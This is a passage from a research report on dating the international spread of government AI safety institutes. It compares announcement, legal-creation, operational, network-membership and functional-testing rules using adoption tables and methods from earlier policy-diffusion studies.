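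NIST's treatment of the American institute's consortium supports the same conclusion. In 2024 the consortium's members, which included companies and universities, contributed to the institute's work. On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "AI Safety Institute" from the consortium's name. Existing members did not have to reapply, but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. An amendment changes an agreement that is still in force, so NIST evidently regarded the consortium as the same one. NIST said in its release that the consortium would continue "some of its previous work" while concentrating on measurement, innovation and adoption. It also said it was restarting a task group on chemical and biological security, so that group must have stopped at some point even though the consortium had not.

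This makes the test very lenient, which is a weakness. A government could let an institute run down until almost nothing happened there, and the adoption would still count as continuing as long as the mandate stood. The United States may be close to this, judging by the Associated Press's account of a tiny division that no longer published its research, but its adoption still counts as continuing under the test.

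Recording the date of an institute's last published evaluation in a separate column is better than tightening the test, because an institute that publishes nothing for six months may be shutting down, short of staff or working on something secret. The institute can be labelled dormant after, say, twelve months without an evaluation. Researchers studying decisions can then ignore dormancy, while those studying capacity can treat it as an exit. Twelve months is arbitrary, so researchers should check whether using six or eighteen would change their results.

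A more basic objection is that the test ignores what the word "safety" meant. If what spread after Bletchley was concern about the safety of advanced AI, then a government that removed the word and rewrote the mission has arguably abandoned the idea, whatever work its staff still do. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a study of ideas, and it applies better to the United States, where the mission changed, than to Britain. The dataset should therefore record changes of name and mission as separate events.

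A general rule that ended Britain's adoption with the renaming in February 2025 would be difficult to accept, though. When Germany decided to found its institute in June 2026, it used the British one as its model, according to both Wildberger and Bitkom. Under that rule, Germany would have copied an AI safety institute from a country that no longer had one.

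## How have studies of other institutions and laws dated adoption?

Researchers who study the spread of treaties, agencies and laws have had to solve many of the problems that Germany and Britain pose for a coder. The most useful comparisons are studies of investment treaties, regulatory agencies, human rights institutions and privacy laws. In each field, researchers usually gave an adopter a single date, based on a formal act. They reported much less often how changing a rule affected their results.

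### Investment treaties

A bilateral investment treaty sets out how two governments will treat investors from each other's country, and typically lets those investors take disputes to international arbitration. The treaty enters into force after ministers sign it, sometimes years later. This delay is much like the one between announcing an AI safety institute and opening it.

Elkins, Guzman and Simmons (2006), in *Competing for Capital*, dated bilateral investment treaties by signature. They reasoned that signing is closer to the moment when a government deliberates and is also the event that sends investors a signal. They cited a 1998 UN report, which observed that governments ratify the great majority of these treaties, so markets react to the signature.

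Elkins and colleagues used a pair of countries in a given year as their unit, from 1958, the year before the first treaty, to 1 January 2000. A pair leaves the risk set when it signs its first treaty, so the 40 or so pairs that later signed another count only once. They left out pairs of rich countries, which seldom sign such treaties with each other, and this removed 125 treaties. About 6,800 pairs and just over 1,100 treaties remained. They also had to choose between lists of treaties, since the UN's list had more than 200 that the World Bank's lacked for the same years.

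They wanted to know whether developing countries sign treaties because their rivals for foreign investment have done so. For each country, they averaged the number of treaties held by other developing countries, giving more weight to its closest competitors. Suppose a country has only two rivals. One exports similar goods, has a weight of 1.5 and holds 20 treaties, while the other exports different goods, has a weight of 0.5 and holds four. The weighted average is (1.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4) / (1.5 + 0.5), or 16.

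When Elkins and colleagues measured rivalry by export products, each additional treaty in this average was associated with an 11% higher hazard of signing. The increase was 5% when they measured rivalry by shared export markets, and 4% when they measured it by similarity of workforces and infrastructure. Treaties among countries that shared a religion, language or former colonial power made no visible difference. Use of International Monetary Fund credits, which they treated as a sign of possible coercion, was associated with a hazard about 40% higher. They also found some evidence of learning.

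Elkins and colleagues date a country's own treaties by signature but count only treaties in force when they measure what rivals have done. A signed but unratified treaty therefore counts as an adoption by the country that signed it, but not yet as an influence on its rivals. They also tried counting the treaties that rivals had signed in the previous year, and the results were "largely comparable". This check is useful, but it still dates adoption by signature. No rerun of their model with entry into force as the adoption date could be found.

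Brazil shows what such a rerun might change. It signed its first treaty in 1994 and had signed ten by the late 1990s, but none had entered into force. If treaties counted only once they entered into force, Brazil would have had no adoptions. Ten treaties among more than 1,100 are unlikely to change the main result, but a study of AI safety institutes might have only ten adoptions in total.

Some signature dates also depend on when an organiser scheduled a meeting. In 2001 France paid for a round of talks among 20 mostly French-speaking participants, which produced 42 treaties. Elkins and colleagues doubted that much capital would flow between Burkina Faso and Chad, and conceded that their theory had trouble explaining such treaties. The talks took place after their data ended, so the treaties did not affect their estimates. A study of AI safety institutes cannot avoid the problem this way,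 because its data begin with a summit.

### Regulatory agencies

To date the adoption of an agency, researchers look for the law or decree that created it. *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies*, by Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín, covers 48 countries and 15 sectors, such as electricity, food safety and telecommunications, from 1966 to 2007. It treats each sector in each country as a separate unit, which gives 48 × 15 = 720 cases where a government could have set up an agency.

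The Bulgarian economist Атанасов, in *Актуално емпирично изследване върху процеса на регулаторната агенцификация в света*, describes the researchers' coding rules in detail. An agency had to focus on regulation and have its own organisational identity, which excluded units of a larger ministry. The researchers did not measure how independent an agency was. They took most of their information from the agencies' websites, usually from the founding laws and decrees posted there, and used other sources to include agencies without websites.

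The requirement of a separate identity would not suit AI safety institutes well. It would exclude the British and Australian institutes, which are parts of ministries, but include a small office with its own legal form. The requirement makes more sense for regulators, because putting a regulator outside the ministry helps keep ministers out of decisions about, for example, electricity prices. An institute that only tests and advises has less need to be separate.

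Jordana and colleagues' treatment of existing agencies is more useful. They counted an agency's expansion into a second sector as a new creation. By analogy, Singapore's adoption dates from May 2024, when the Digital Trust Centre was designated as its AI safety institute, not from the Centre's founding. Atanasov's wording of the dating rule could also mean the year the agency itself began, but that reading would not fit well with counting the expansion as a new creation.

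Where a country had several agencies in one sector, the researchers used the oldest. This rule is simple and easy to repeat, but it gives earlier adoption dates. For AI safety institutes, it would pick France's evaluation centre over its later coalition, and it could pick Germany's Federal Office for Information Security over the new institute. The rule needs a strict definition of what the body must do, or it will date adoption from whichever agency first took an interest in AI.

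Jordana and colleagues found almost no case in which a government closed an agency completely, so they hardly needed a rule for when adoption ends. They did find many mergers, name changes and reorganisations, and they treated adoption as lasting through them. This supports coding the renamed British and American institutes as continuing.

The number of new agencies rose from fewer than five a year before the 1980s to more than 15 a year between the 1990s and 2002. By the end of 2007, about 73% of the 720 places had one. The researchers traced this growth through four channels: governments could follow the same sector abroad, other sectors at home, particular countries that mattered to them, or particular sectors that mattered to them. The importance of each channel changed as the agencies spread.

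An earlier version of the study, *The Global Diffusion of Regulatory Agencies* (2009), used 16 sectors and data going back to the 1920s and also found four channels. The main conclusion therefore held when the period and the list of sectors changed. I found no test of whether it would hold with a different adoption date, such as the day an agency hired its first head or issued its first decision.

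Gilardi (2005) did a narrower study, of European regulators that were at least partly independent of government. He concluded that governments had copied one another, and that what an independent regulator symbolised mattered more than what it did. If the same is true of AI safety institutes, a rule that ignores names and announcements would leave out what spread. Comparing his results with those of Jordana and colleagues cannot show whether independence should be part of the definition, because the two studies also covered different countries and used different methods.

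Two of the researchers behind the 48-country study later helped to record more about each agency. *Agency proliferation and the globalization of the regulatory state* (Jordana, Fernández i Marín and Bianculli, 2018) describes the institutional features of 799 agencies in 115 countries. Readers who want a stricter definition can apply it to such data without rereading the founding laws. The same approach would suit AI safety institutes, since people disagree so much about which features are essential.

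### Human rights institutions

Different kinds of bodies may claim the title of national human rights institution, a labelling problem closer to the one with AI safety institutes. Some are commissions with a broad mandate to promote and protect human rights, and others are classical ombudsman offices, which mainly handle citizens' complaints about how officials have treated them.

Koo and Ramirez, in *National Incorporation of Global Human Rights*, analysed the two types separately for 1966 to 2004. They used event history analysis to compare two explanations for why governments set up such bodies. The first is that conditions at home make it easy and reasonable to do so. The second is influences from abroad, including the number of human rights organisations and conferences, the number of countries that have already adopted, and a country's links to international bodies.

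Koo and Ramirez found support for both explanations, home conditions and the outside world, for commissions, but only the outside world seemed to matter for ombudsman offices. This is the clearest evidence from the four fields that what researchers choose to count can change the explanation. A researcher who counted both types together would have estimated a single average effect for home conditions and could easily have missed the difference.

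The lesson for AI safety institutes is to record whether each one is a new unit, a designated centre or a consortium, because governments may found these for different reasons. But there are far fewer institutes, and splitting ten adopters into two types would leave about five of each. A difference between groups that small would have to be very large to be distinguishable from chance.

Koo and Ramirez compared different types of body, but not different ways of dating them. They refer to the "founding" of an ombudsman office, which in everyday use could mean the law establishing it, the first appointment or the opening. We found no study that dates the same human rights institutions in several of these ways and compares the results.

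Kim (2013) used a demanding definition when he studied why governments in the developing world adopt such bodies. He counted only permanent, independent, national institutions with statutory powers. More than 100 UN members had one by the time he wrote, and he found that international human rights organisations were crucial to their spread. Applied to AI, his requirement for statutory powers would exclude the American institute of 2024 and the German one.

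Kim also remarks that these institutions can start to act independently even in adverse conditions. That is a reason to keep weak bodies in a dataset and record their weakness separately. A government may found an office for show, and its staff may later take the job seriously. If the coder had left the office out at the start, the dataset would date it years after the decision that created it.

Human rights researchers can also use outside ratings of an institution's quality. The Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993, set minimum standards for national human rights institutions, including a broad legal mandate, independence from government and adequate funding. A global alliance of these institutions reviews its members against the principles and gives an A to those that comply fully and a B to those that comply in part.

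The accreditation date would be a poor adoption date because an institution has to exist and apply before the alliance can accredit it. It is more useful in a second column beside the founding date. The alliance can also lower an institution's grade, so researchers can date a sign of decline without claiming that the country has abandoned its institution.

We found no comparable standard for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have published a mission statement and guidance on evaluations, but apparently no conditions for joining and no reviews of existing members. Kenya was admitted without an institute, which suggests that any conditions were loose. Coders therefore should not treat membership as accreditation. They have to write and defend their own standard.

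### Privacy laws

Graham Greenleaf, a legal scholar in Australia, has published regular counts of the world's data privacy laws. He counted 109 countries with such laws in 2015 and 162 in 2023, and the series goes back to Sweden's law of 1973. A country counts if it has a law covering most of its private sector, its national public sector or both. The law must also contain most of a basic set of privacy principles, modelled on OECD guidelines, and provide some official means of enforcement.

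This is a form of functional equivalence, since the law's title does not matter. The rule is much easier to apply to laws than it would be to institutes, because the coder can check a law's published text for the principles. Evidence of an institute's work is spread across test results, staff lists and press releases, and some of the work is secret.

Greenleaf generally counts a privacy law from its enactment, even if its main duties begin later. South Africa's parliament passed its law in 2013, but most of the duties did not apply until July 2020. His main findings are that privacy laws have spread faster over time and that by 2015 most countries with such laws were outside Europe. I found no published comparison that redraws his curve using the dates the laws took effect.

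If every country waited the same time between enactment and enforcement, dating adoption by enforcement instead of enactment would move the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. For AI safety institutes the delays clearly differ, as the American and German cases show, so the shape could change too.

Greenleaf also differs from Elkins and colleagues on whether to count places that are not independent states. Greenleaf includes Hong Kong, which has its own privacy law, while Elkins and colleagues dropped Hong Kong's 14 investment treaties because it was not on their list of independent states. Both choices are reasonable. A place that can pass a privacy law belongs in a count of such laws, and by the same argument the European Union would belong in a list of AI safety bodies even though it is not a country.

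### Counting the parts of a policy

All of these studies treat adoption as yes or no, which works badly for policies that governments can adopt piece by piece. Boehmke (2008), in *Approaches to Modeling the Adoption and Diffusion of Policies with Multiple Components*, gives the example of pain management, for which one research group recommended eight measures to American states. It is hard to say whether a state needs one of the eight, at least four, or all of them to count as having adopted a pain policy.

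His solution is to give each state a separate row for each part of the policy in each year. A state that adopts one part leaves the risk set for that part but stays in it for the others. The researcher can then estimate a separate model for each part, or pool the parts in one model and decide which effects should be the same for all of them. The researcher can also treat the parts as interchangeable and model only whether a state adopted any new part that year.

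The table below applies these options to four countries from 2024 to 2026 and divides adoption into two parts, announcing an institute and joining the Network. Australia joined the Network in 2024 and announced an institute in 2025. Kenya joined in 2024 but has not announced an institute. India announced an institute in 2025 and Germany did in 2026, but neither has joined the Network. Each row of data covers one country in one year, except in the pooled model, where each row covers one part of adoption for one country in one year.

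| Model | Rows of data | Events | Australia's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | 10 | 3 | 2025 |
| Membership only | 8 | 2 | 2024 |
| Both parts, pooled | 18 | 5 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Any new part in a year | 11 | 5 | 2024 and 2025 |
| First part only | 7 | 4 | 2024 |

The pooled model has the most rows and records that Australia joined before it announced. But its five events come from only four countries, and Australia's two are probably related. Boehmke suggests grouping the data by state when calculating the margin of error, so that related events don't count as independent evidence. Grouping helps less when there are very few countries.

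Another option is to count how many parts a state adopts each year. A model of these counts has to account for how many parts the state still lacks, because a state that lacks only one cannot adopt three. Counting keeps information that a yes-or-no measure would lose. Germany's decision of 8 June 2026 was both a public commitment and a formal act, so it would count as two parts if the coder tracked both.

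Boehmke tried the different models on state laws about obesity, using data from all 50 American states from 1998 to 2005. He divided the laws into eleven parts, such as physical education, school nutrition and protection for restaurants against lawsuits. He wanted to see whether states were more likely to act when their neighbours had.

Boehmke modelled ten of the parts separately and found only one statistically significant effect of neighbours, a negative one for transport and infrastructure. When he pooled all eleven, neighbours appeared to have a strong positive effect. That effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant once he allowed each part its own underlying rate of adoption. It also disappeared when he treated the parts as interchangeable. Boehmke cautions that the models answer different questions and need not agree, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge how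 much states copy each other.

The change in the pooled model probably arose because some parts were popular everywhere. States passed physical education measures 67 times and restaurant labelling measures only three times. A state that acts on physical education will usually have neighbours that have done so too, whether or not they influenced it. If a model doesn't account for how common each measure is, popularity can look like influence. The same could happen with AI safety institutes, because announcements are common and published evaluations of advanced models are rare.

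Boehmke's approach fits an institute's functions better than the stages of its creation. He warns that if adopting one part practically requires adopting another, it may be better to treat them as one. An announcement, a founding decision and the arrival of staff are usually stages in creating a single body, so his warning applies to them. But a government can fund research without running tests, or write guidance without doing either, so a coder could date each function separately.

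None of these methods solves the shortage of cases. The first model that Elkins and colleagues report has 27 explanatory variables and 1,125 treaties, or about 42 treaties per variable. At that ratio, ten institutes would be too few to support even one variable. A study of institutes can still use the older studies' rules for dates, existing agencies and separate parts. But it would have to test one or two explanations at a time and show how the answer changes when one country's adoption date is changed.

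## What does the spread look like under each rule?

Thirteen jurisdictions have some claim to an AI safety institute, which is few enough to date each one under all five rules and compare the curves. They are the ten members of the Network plus India, Germany and China. The European Union counts as one jurisdiction alongside France and Germany, which suits a descriptive list. A search of news from 2025 and 2026 found no other claimant backed by a government document, though it could easily have missed a small body with a local name.

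### Thresholds and dates

Each rule needs a threshold before anyone can apply it:

- Announcement requires a named body, or one whose tasks and hosts the government has described as fully as Germany did in June 2026.
- Legal creation accepts any official act or founding paper, including a designation.
- Operational start requires a head in post, staff recruited for the body, or technical work published in its name, whichever comes first. Officials on loan from other agencies are not enough.
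- Membership begins when the Network first lists the jurisdiction.
- The functional test requires that a public body has tested an advanced AI model, or an agent built on one, for safety risks. Plans, guidance and research grants don't count.

In the table, "by" means a source shows the event had happened by that date but doesn't show exactly when. A dash means we found no document that supports a date.

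| Jurisdiction | Announcement | Legal creation | Operational start | Membership | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 26 Oct 2023 | 2 Nov 2023 | 18 Jun 2023 | 20 Nov 2024 | By 3 Nov 2023 |
| US | 1 Nov 2023 | By Feb 2024 | 2 Feb 2024 | 20 Nov 2024 | By 20 Nov 2024 |
| Japan | Dec 2023 | Feb 2024 | 4 Feb 2024 | 20 Nov 2024 | – |
| EU | 24 Jan 2024 | 21 Feb 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 20 Nov 2024 | Sep 2026 |
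| Canada | 7 Apr 2024 | By Jun 2025 | By Jul 2026 | 20 Nov 2024 | – |
| South Korea | May 2024 | By Aug 2025 | By Nov 2026 | 20 Nov 2024 | By Nov 2026 |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | By 20 Nov 2024 | 20 Nov 2024 | By 20 Nov 2024 |
| France | By Jul 2024 | By Jul 2024 | 1 Jul 2024 | 20 Nov 2024 | – |
| India | Jan 2025 | By Mar 2026 | – | – | – |
| Australia | 25 Nov 2025 | By Nov 2026 | 2026 | 20 Nov 2024 | – |
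| Germany | 8 Jun 2026 | 8 Jun 2026 | – | – | – |
| Kenya | – | – | – | 20 Nov 2024 | – |
| China | – | – | – | – | – |

The membership column and most of the British, European, Singaporean and Australian dates come from government documents. The announcement dates for Japan and South Korea, and every French date except membership, come from secondary sources, so a coder with more time should check those first.

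### Where the sources conflict

Most accounts date the first two institutes to November 2023, but the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced Britain's a few days earlier. Tech Monitor reported that he revealed the plan on the Thursday before the summit, and the government's transcript, Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), dates the speech to 26 October. The November date is that of the launch, which LBC's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says* (2023) reported on 2 November, adding that Sunak had "first announced" the institute the week before.

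The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also appeared on 2 November. Ministers presented it to Parliament as a command paper, which is a formal policy statement, not a law. Such a paper is enough for legal creation under a rule that accepts administrative acts. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the new body as putting the existing taskforce "on a permanent footing".

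Britain's functional date comes from a report published the next day. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, wrote that the institute would continue the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while its work on uses of AI in the public sector stayed with the ministry. The evaluations were therefore already under way. The operational date, 18 June 2023, marks a leadership appointment at the taskforce. A coder who counts from the institute instead would use 2 November.

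The American institute's announcement is easy to date, but its legal creation is not. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* says the department "will establish" the institute through NIST. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI)* dates this announcement to 1 November 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, covering the same announcement, says the department "has created" the institute.

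The official notice that named the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, is inconsistent about whether the institute already existed. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes the institute as one that "will be established" at NIST and, two sentences later, as one that "was established" there. It probably did exist by then, since it had a director. The Centre for Future Generations dates the appointment to 2 February 2024, so the table puts legal creation at February 2024 at the latest. About a year after President Biden's order of October 2023, the US Department of Commerce claimed to have "established, staffed and stood up" the institute, without saying when it completed each step.

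A more lenient operational rule would move the American date back to 17 November 2023, when people attended a "U.S. AI Safety Institute workshop" at the Commerce building (NIST, 2023). But a department can hold a workshop about an institute before the institute exists, and the event is not evidence that the institute had a head or staff.

One source gives January 2024 as the founding date of Japan's AI safety institute, and others give February. The January date comes from a headline about Kishida's announcement in December 2023, when the opening was still planned. Araujo and colleagues put the actual founding in February. A coder who copied the headline's date would have recorded a plan as an event, an easy mistake with any institute that opens later than planned.

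The exact day for Japan, 4 February, comes from the Centre for Future Generations' comparison of institutes, which has a column for the appointment of executive leaders. That column mixes different events. For Singapore, it gives the launch of the Digital Trust Centre in June 2022, not its later designation. For France, it gives 1 July 2024. Three French cells use that date because no other date for the French evaluation centre could be found.

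France also has a second possible body, a later coalition called the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). In July 2026 the British institute AISI credited INESIA with a paper on setting priorities for evaluations. If the coder counts only INESIA, the French announcement falls between October 2024, when CSIS was still waiting for one, and June 2025, when Singer and colleagues described the coalition.

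The Centre for Future Generations left South Korea and Canada out of its September 2024 comparison because neither had "announced substantial detail" about its plans. Canada had already promised money by then, in a speech on 7 April cited by Araujo and colleagues. Singer and colleagues provide evidence that Canada's institute existed by June 2025. The earliest dated work found for this report in the institute's name is a paper on what evaluators should disclose, which AISI listed in July 2026, but the institute had probably started work well before then.

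South Korea's evidence is weaker still. Segun and colleagues treated its institute as established in August 2025, but they were wrong about Australia in the same sentence. The institute's test of AI agents with Singapore is good evidence that it was working, but the material at hand doesn't include the test's date.

Singapore may have started testing a few months earlier than the table shows. A brief from the Centre for Future Generations credited it with "red-teaming a frontier model" (attacking an advanced model to find its weaknesses) by September 2024. But according to the same brief, only the British institute's evaluations were public at the time. The table therefore dates Singapore's testing from the Network's joint test, which NIST reported on 20 November 2024.

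India's membership cell is empty, even though UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported in early 2026 that the Network planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit. Hosting a meeting did not make India a member, and AISI's July 2026 membership list still had the same ten names.

China's row is empty because no government act is known to have founded its association, and it is unclear which of the members that test models are public bodies.

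### The cumulative counts

The counts in the rest of this section are calculated here from the table of dates, as no published source gives them. Each column shows the total at the end of the month. In a range, the lower figure includes only adoptions that the sources place in or before that month, and the higher figure adds those that could have happened by then.

| Rule | Nov 2023 | May 2024 | Nov 2024 | Feb 2025 | Dec 2025 | Nov 2026 |
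|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Legal creation | 1–2 | 5 | 6–8 | 6–9 | 8–10 | 11 |
| Operational start | 1 | 4 | 6–8 | 6–8 | 6–8 | 9 |
| Membership | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Functional test | 1 | 1 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

The announcement curve climbs steeply for seven months, then slows to roughly one new adopter every seven or eight months. The legal creation curve lags behind it but reaches the same total. The operational curve rises more slowly and ends two countries lower, because India and Germany have announced institutes that do not yet meet the threshold. The membership curve is a single vertical step. The functional curve stays near the bottom throughout.

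The possible starting dates for the EU AI Office range from 24 May to 16 June 2024. Using the June date lowers the operational count for May 2024 from four to three. A count at the end of June would be the same either way.

The membership figures are most reliable for the middle of the period, because the UK government published the full list on 9 December 2025. The figure for November 2026 uses the July list, because no later one could be found.

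These differences are large enough to make ordinary statements ambiguous. On the day of Germany's decision in June 2026, Rhein-Zeitung ran a news agency report that many states already had such institutes. Just before that decision, ten states had one by the announcement or membership rule, and three or four did by the functional test.

### How fast the first five came

| Rule | First adopter | Fifth adopter | Time between them | Most documented in one month |
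|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | UK, 26 Oct 2023 | Canada, 7 Apr 2024 | 164 days | 2 (May 2024) |
| Legal creation | UK, 2 Nov 2023 | Singapore, 22 May 2024 | 202 days | 3 (Feb 2024) |
| Operational start | UK, 18 Jun 2023 | France, 1 Jul 2024 | 379 days | 2 (Feb 2024) |
| Membership | All ten, 20 Nov 2024 | All ten, 20 Nov 2024 | 0 days | 10 (Nov 2024) |
| Functional test | UK, by 3 Nov 2023 | EU or South Korea, Sep 2026 at the earliest | About 34 months or more | 2 (Nov 2024) |

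Britain comes first under the four rules that date jurisdictions separately, but sometimes by very little. If the American announcement of 1 November 2023 also counts as the act that created the institute, the United States becomes the first legal adopter by one day. If Singapore's start is the launch of the Digital Trust Centre in June 2022, Singapore becomes the first operational adopter. That change also increases the time from first to fifth adopter from 379 to 728 days and makes the EU the fifth adopter instead of France.

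Counting Britain as operational from 2 November 2023, rather than from the start of its taskforce, shortens the interval from 379 days to 242. A researcher could therefore describe the first five institutes as opening within eight months, within about a year or within two years, using the same operational rule and public record.

The busiest month also depends on the rule and on how the coder handles uncertain dates. Under the announcement rule it is May 2024, when South Korea and Singapore made their announcements around the Seoul summit. If the coder follows the usual accounts and dates Sunak's announcement to November 2023, that month ties with May. Under the legal creation rule the busiest month is February 2024, with three adoptions, but one of them is the American institute, which might belong in November 2023. Because the exact dates for Canada and South Korea are missing, they could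 add one or two adoptions to a later month under both the legal and the operational rules.

### The choice of denominator

To calculate the share of governments that have adopted an institute, a researcher must first decide which governments could have adopted one. Three obvious candidate lists are the 28 countries and the European Union that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, the 38 countries that were then members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the 193 members of the United Nations.

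The next table applies each list to the totals for November 2026. Each count includes only the adopters on that list.

| Rule | Bletchley signatories (29) | OECD members (38) | UN members (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 11 (37.9%) | 8 (21.1%) | 10 (5.2%) |
| Legal creation | 11 (37.9%) | 8 (21.1%) | 10 (5.2%) |
| Operational start | 9 (31.0%) | 7 (18.4%) | 8 (4.1%) |
| Membership | 10 (34.5%) | 7 (18.4%) | 9 (4.7%) |
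| Functional test | 5 (17.2%) | 3 (7.9%) | 4 (2.1%) |

Under the announcement rule, a writer could use the same events to report that more than a third of governments have adopted an institute, or about one in twenty, depending on which governments are counted. A writer can also easily get the share wrong by dividing the full count by a list that omits some of the adopters. For example, dividing eleven announcements by 38 OECD members gives 28.9%, but three of the eleven adopters (the EU, Singapore and India) are not OECD members.

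Among OECD countries, operational start and membership both give 18.4%, and they pick out the same seven countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two rules differ on Kenya, which is outside the OECD. Within the OECD, membership is a good substitute for identifying which countries had a working institute in late 2026, but not for dating when each institute started, since Australia joined the Network more than a year before its institute was operational.

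All thirteen jurisdictions in the table of dates signed the Bletchley Declaration. The UN list therefore adds 165 countries, none of which is an adopter.

The Bletchley list is probably the best of the three for the main analysis. It was fixed before nearly all the adoptions, and it includes 16 signatories with no claim to an institute, such as Brazil, Israel and Switzerland, to compare with the adopters. Its weakness is that the British government chose the guests and presumably invited countries with an interest in advanced AI, which were also the most likely to found an institute. A researcher should report the OECD figures beside it, because OECD membership had nothing to do with AI safety.

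### Whether the pace rose or fell

The list also provides a risk set for calculating whether adoption sped up or slowed down after Bletchley. The table gives the hazard among the 29 signatories in two six-month periods.

| Rule | Dec 2023 – May 2024 | Jun – Nov 2024 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 5/27 = 18.5% | 1/22 = 4.5% | Falls |
| Legal creation | 3/27 or 4/28 = 11.1% or 14.3% | 1/24 to 3/24 = 4.2% to 12.5% | Probably falls |
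| Operational start | 3/28 = 10.7% | 2/25 to 4/25 = 8.0% to 16.0% | Unclear |
| Membership | 0/29 = 0% | 10/29 = 34.5% | Rises |
| Functional test | 0/28 = 0% | 2/28 to 3/28 = 7.1% to 10.7% | Rises |

The hazard fell under one rule and rose under another. Under the operational-start rule, its direction depends on whether the institutes in Canada and South Korea had started by the end of November 2024. If neither had, the hazard fell slightly. If both had, it rose by half. Both start dates are missing, and finding them would be more useful than any refinement of the model.

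The legal creation rule has a similar but smaller gap. Its hazard rises only if the American institute legally existed in November 2023 and both Canada and South Korea created theirs before December 2024; otherwise it falls.

The choice of denominator has little effect on whether the hazard rises or falls. For announcements by UN members, the hazard falls from 4/191 (2.1%) to 1/187 (0.5%), again about a fourfold drop, but at a much lower level. The denominator matters for claims about how far the institutes have spread, while the dating rule matters for claims about when they spread.

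One more announcement by a signatory between June and November 2024 would have doubled that period's hazard, from 4.5% to 9.1%.

### Changing one decision at a time

Two coders who both use the announcement rule can also produce different curves. The table below starts with the main count and changes one decision in each row.

| Change to the announcement rule | Nov 2023 | May 2024 | Nov 2024 | Feb 2025 | Dec 2025 | Nov 2026 |
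|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Leave out the EU | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Add China's association | 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Date France from its later coalition | 2 | 7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 10 | 11 |
| Date Singapore from June 2022 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| End adoption when a body drops "safety" from its name | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Treat the Seoul Statement as a promise to found an institute | 2 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

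Most of these decisions change the count by one. Leaving out the EU lowers the curve from January 2024 onwards but hardly changes its shape. Counting China's association adds a second adoption to the winter of 2025, close to the Paris summit, and makes that period look busier.

Treating a renaming as the end of adoption has a larger effect. The count stays at eight from November 2024 to December 2025 because the British and American renamings offset the Indian and Australian announcements. A reader who saw only that row could think the idea had stopped spreading, although two more governments had taken it up.

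The last row changes the curve most. If signing the Seoul Statement counts as a promise, six jurisdictions adopt on 21 May 2024: Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore and South Korea. The gradual rise becomes a jump, and only India adopts in the next two and a half years. This curve looks more like the membership curve than the main announcement curve.

### What holds under every rule

With the thresholds used here, more than half of the adoptions recorded under each rule by November 2026 had happened by the end of November 2024, about a year after Bletchley. The share is 8 of 11 for announcement, at least 6 of 11 for legal creation, at least 6 of 9 for operational start, all 10 for membership and at least 3 of 5 for the functional test. None of the curves shows a later surge, although public concern about advanced AI was far greater in 2026 than in 2024.

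There are also few adopters under every rule, at most eleven. Five qualify under all five rules: the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Singapore and South Korea. The EU is on this list only because its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing advanced models in September 2026. If the AI Office itself has to meet the functional test, the list shrinks to four.

Britain's early position is fairly robust too. It comes first except under the membership rule, where it ties with nine others, and in the two variations that put the United States or Singapore ahead. The order behind it is much less stable. Canada is fifth to announce, but the date it began operating is among the hardest to establish. Australia is tenth to announce but joint first to become a member. France is eighth under the announcement rule and fifth under the operational one, because the Canadian, South Korean and Singaporean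 bodies took longer to show signs of work, or at least to leave dated evidence of it.

Whether the spread is still going on also depends on the rule. In 2026, Germany joined the announcement and legal counts, Australia joined the operational count, and the EU joined the functional count, so all four were still rising that year. The membership count has been flat since it began, and Germany's admission to the Network would be its first change in two years.

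## How does the rule change the explanation of why institutes spread?

Nine other jurisdictions had adopted an AI safety institute before Australia under the announcement rule, and between six and eight had under the operational rule. None had under the membership rule, because all ten members joined the Network on the same day. A researcher who asks whether Australia followed others therefore starts with a different number of earlier adopters under each rule, before running any model.

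### From a date to a mechanism

Researchers infer causes from adoption dates in four steps. First, the coder orders the adopters by date. For each country and each month, the researcher then counts how many other countries had already adopted, usually giving more weight to neighbours, allies or trading partners. Next, the researcher compares the countries that adopted that month with those that could have but didn't, and infers influence if more of the adopters' peers had already adopted. Finally, the researcher labels the influence, for example as learning or emulation.

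The weights in the second step matter because an unweighted count of earlier adopters is the same for every country in a given month and only rises over time. Public concern about AI also rose over these years, so a model with an unweighted count could easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

The dating rule affects the first three steps, and each rule tends to favour a different explanation.

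| Rule | Pattern in the dates | Explanation it favours | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Several dates close to summits | Common shock or emulation | Governments saved up news for a summit |
| Legal creation | Uneven delays after the announcement | Domestic law and politics | Missing founding documents |
| Operational start | Dates more spread out | Domestic capacity | Some institutes publish more than others |
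| Membership | Ten adoptions on one day | Coordination | None needed, since the organisers set the date |
| Functional equivalence | Britain or Singapore first, depending on the threshold | Influence from whichever came first | Both began work independently |

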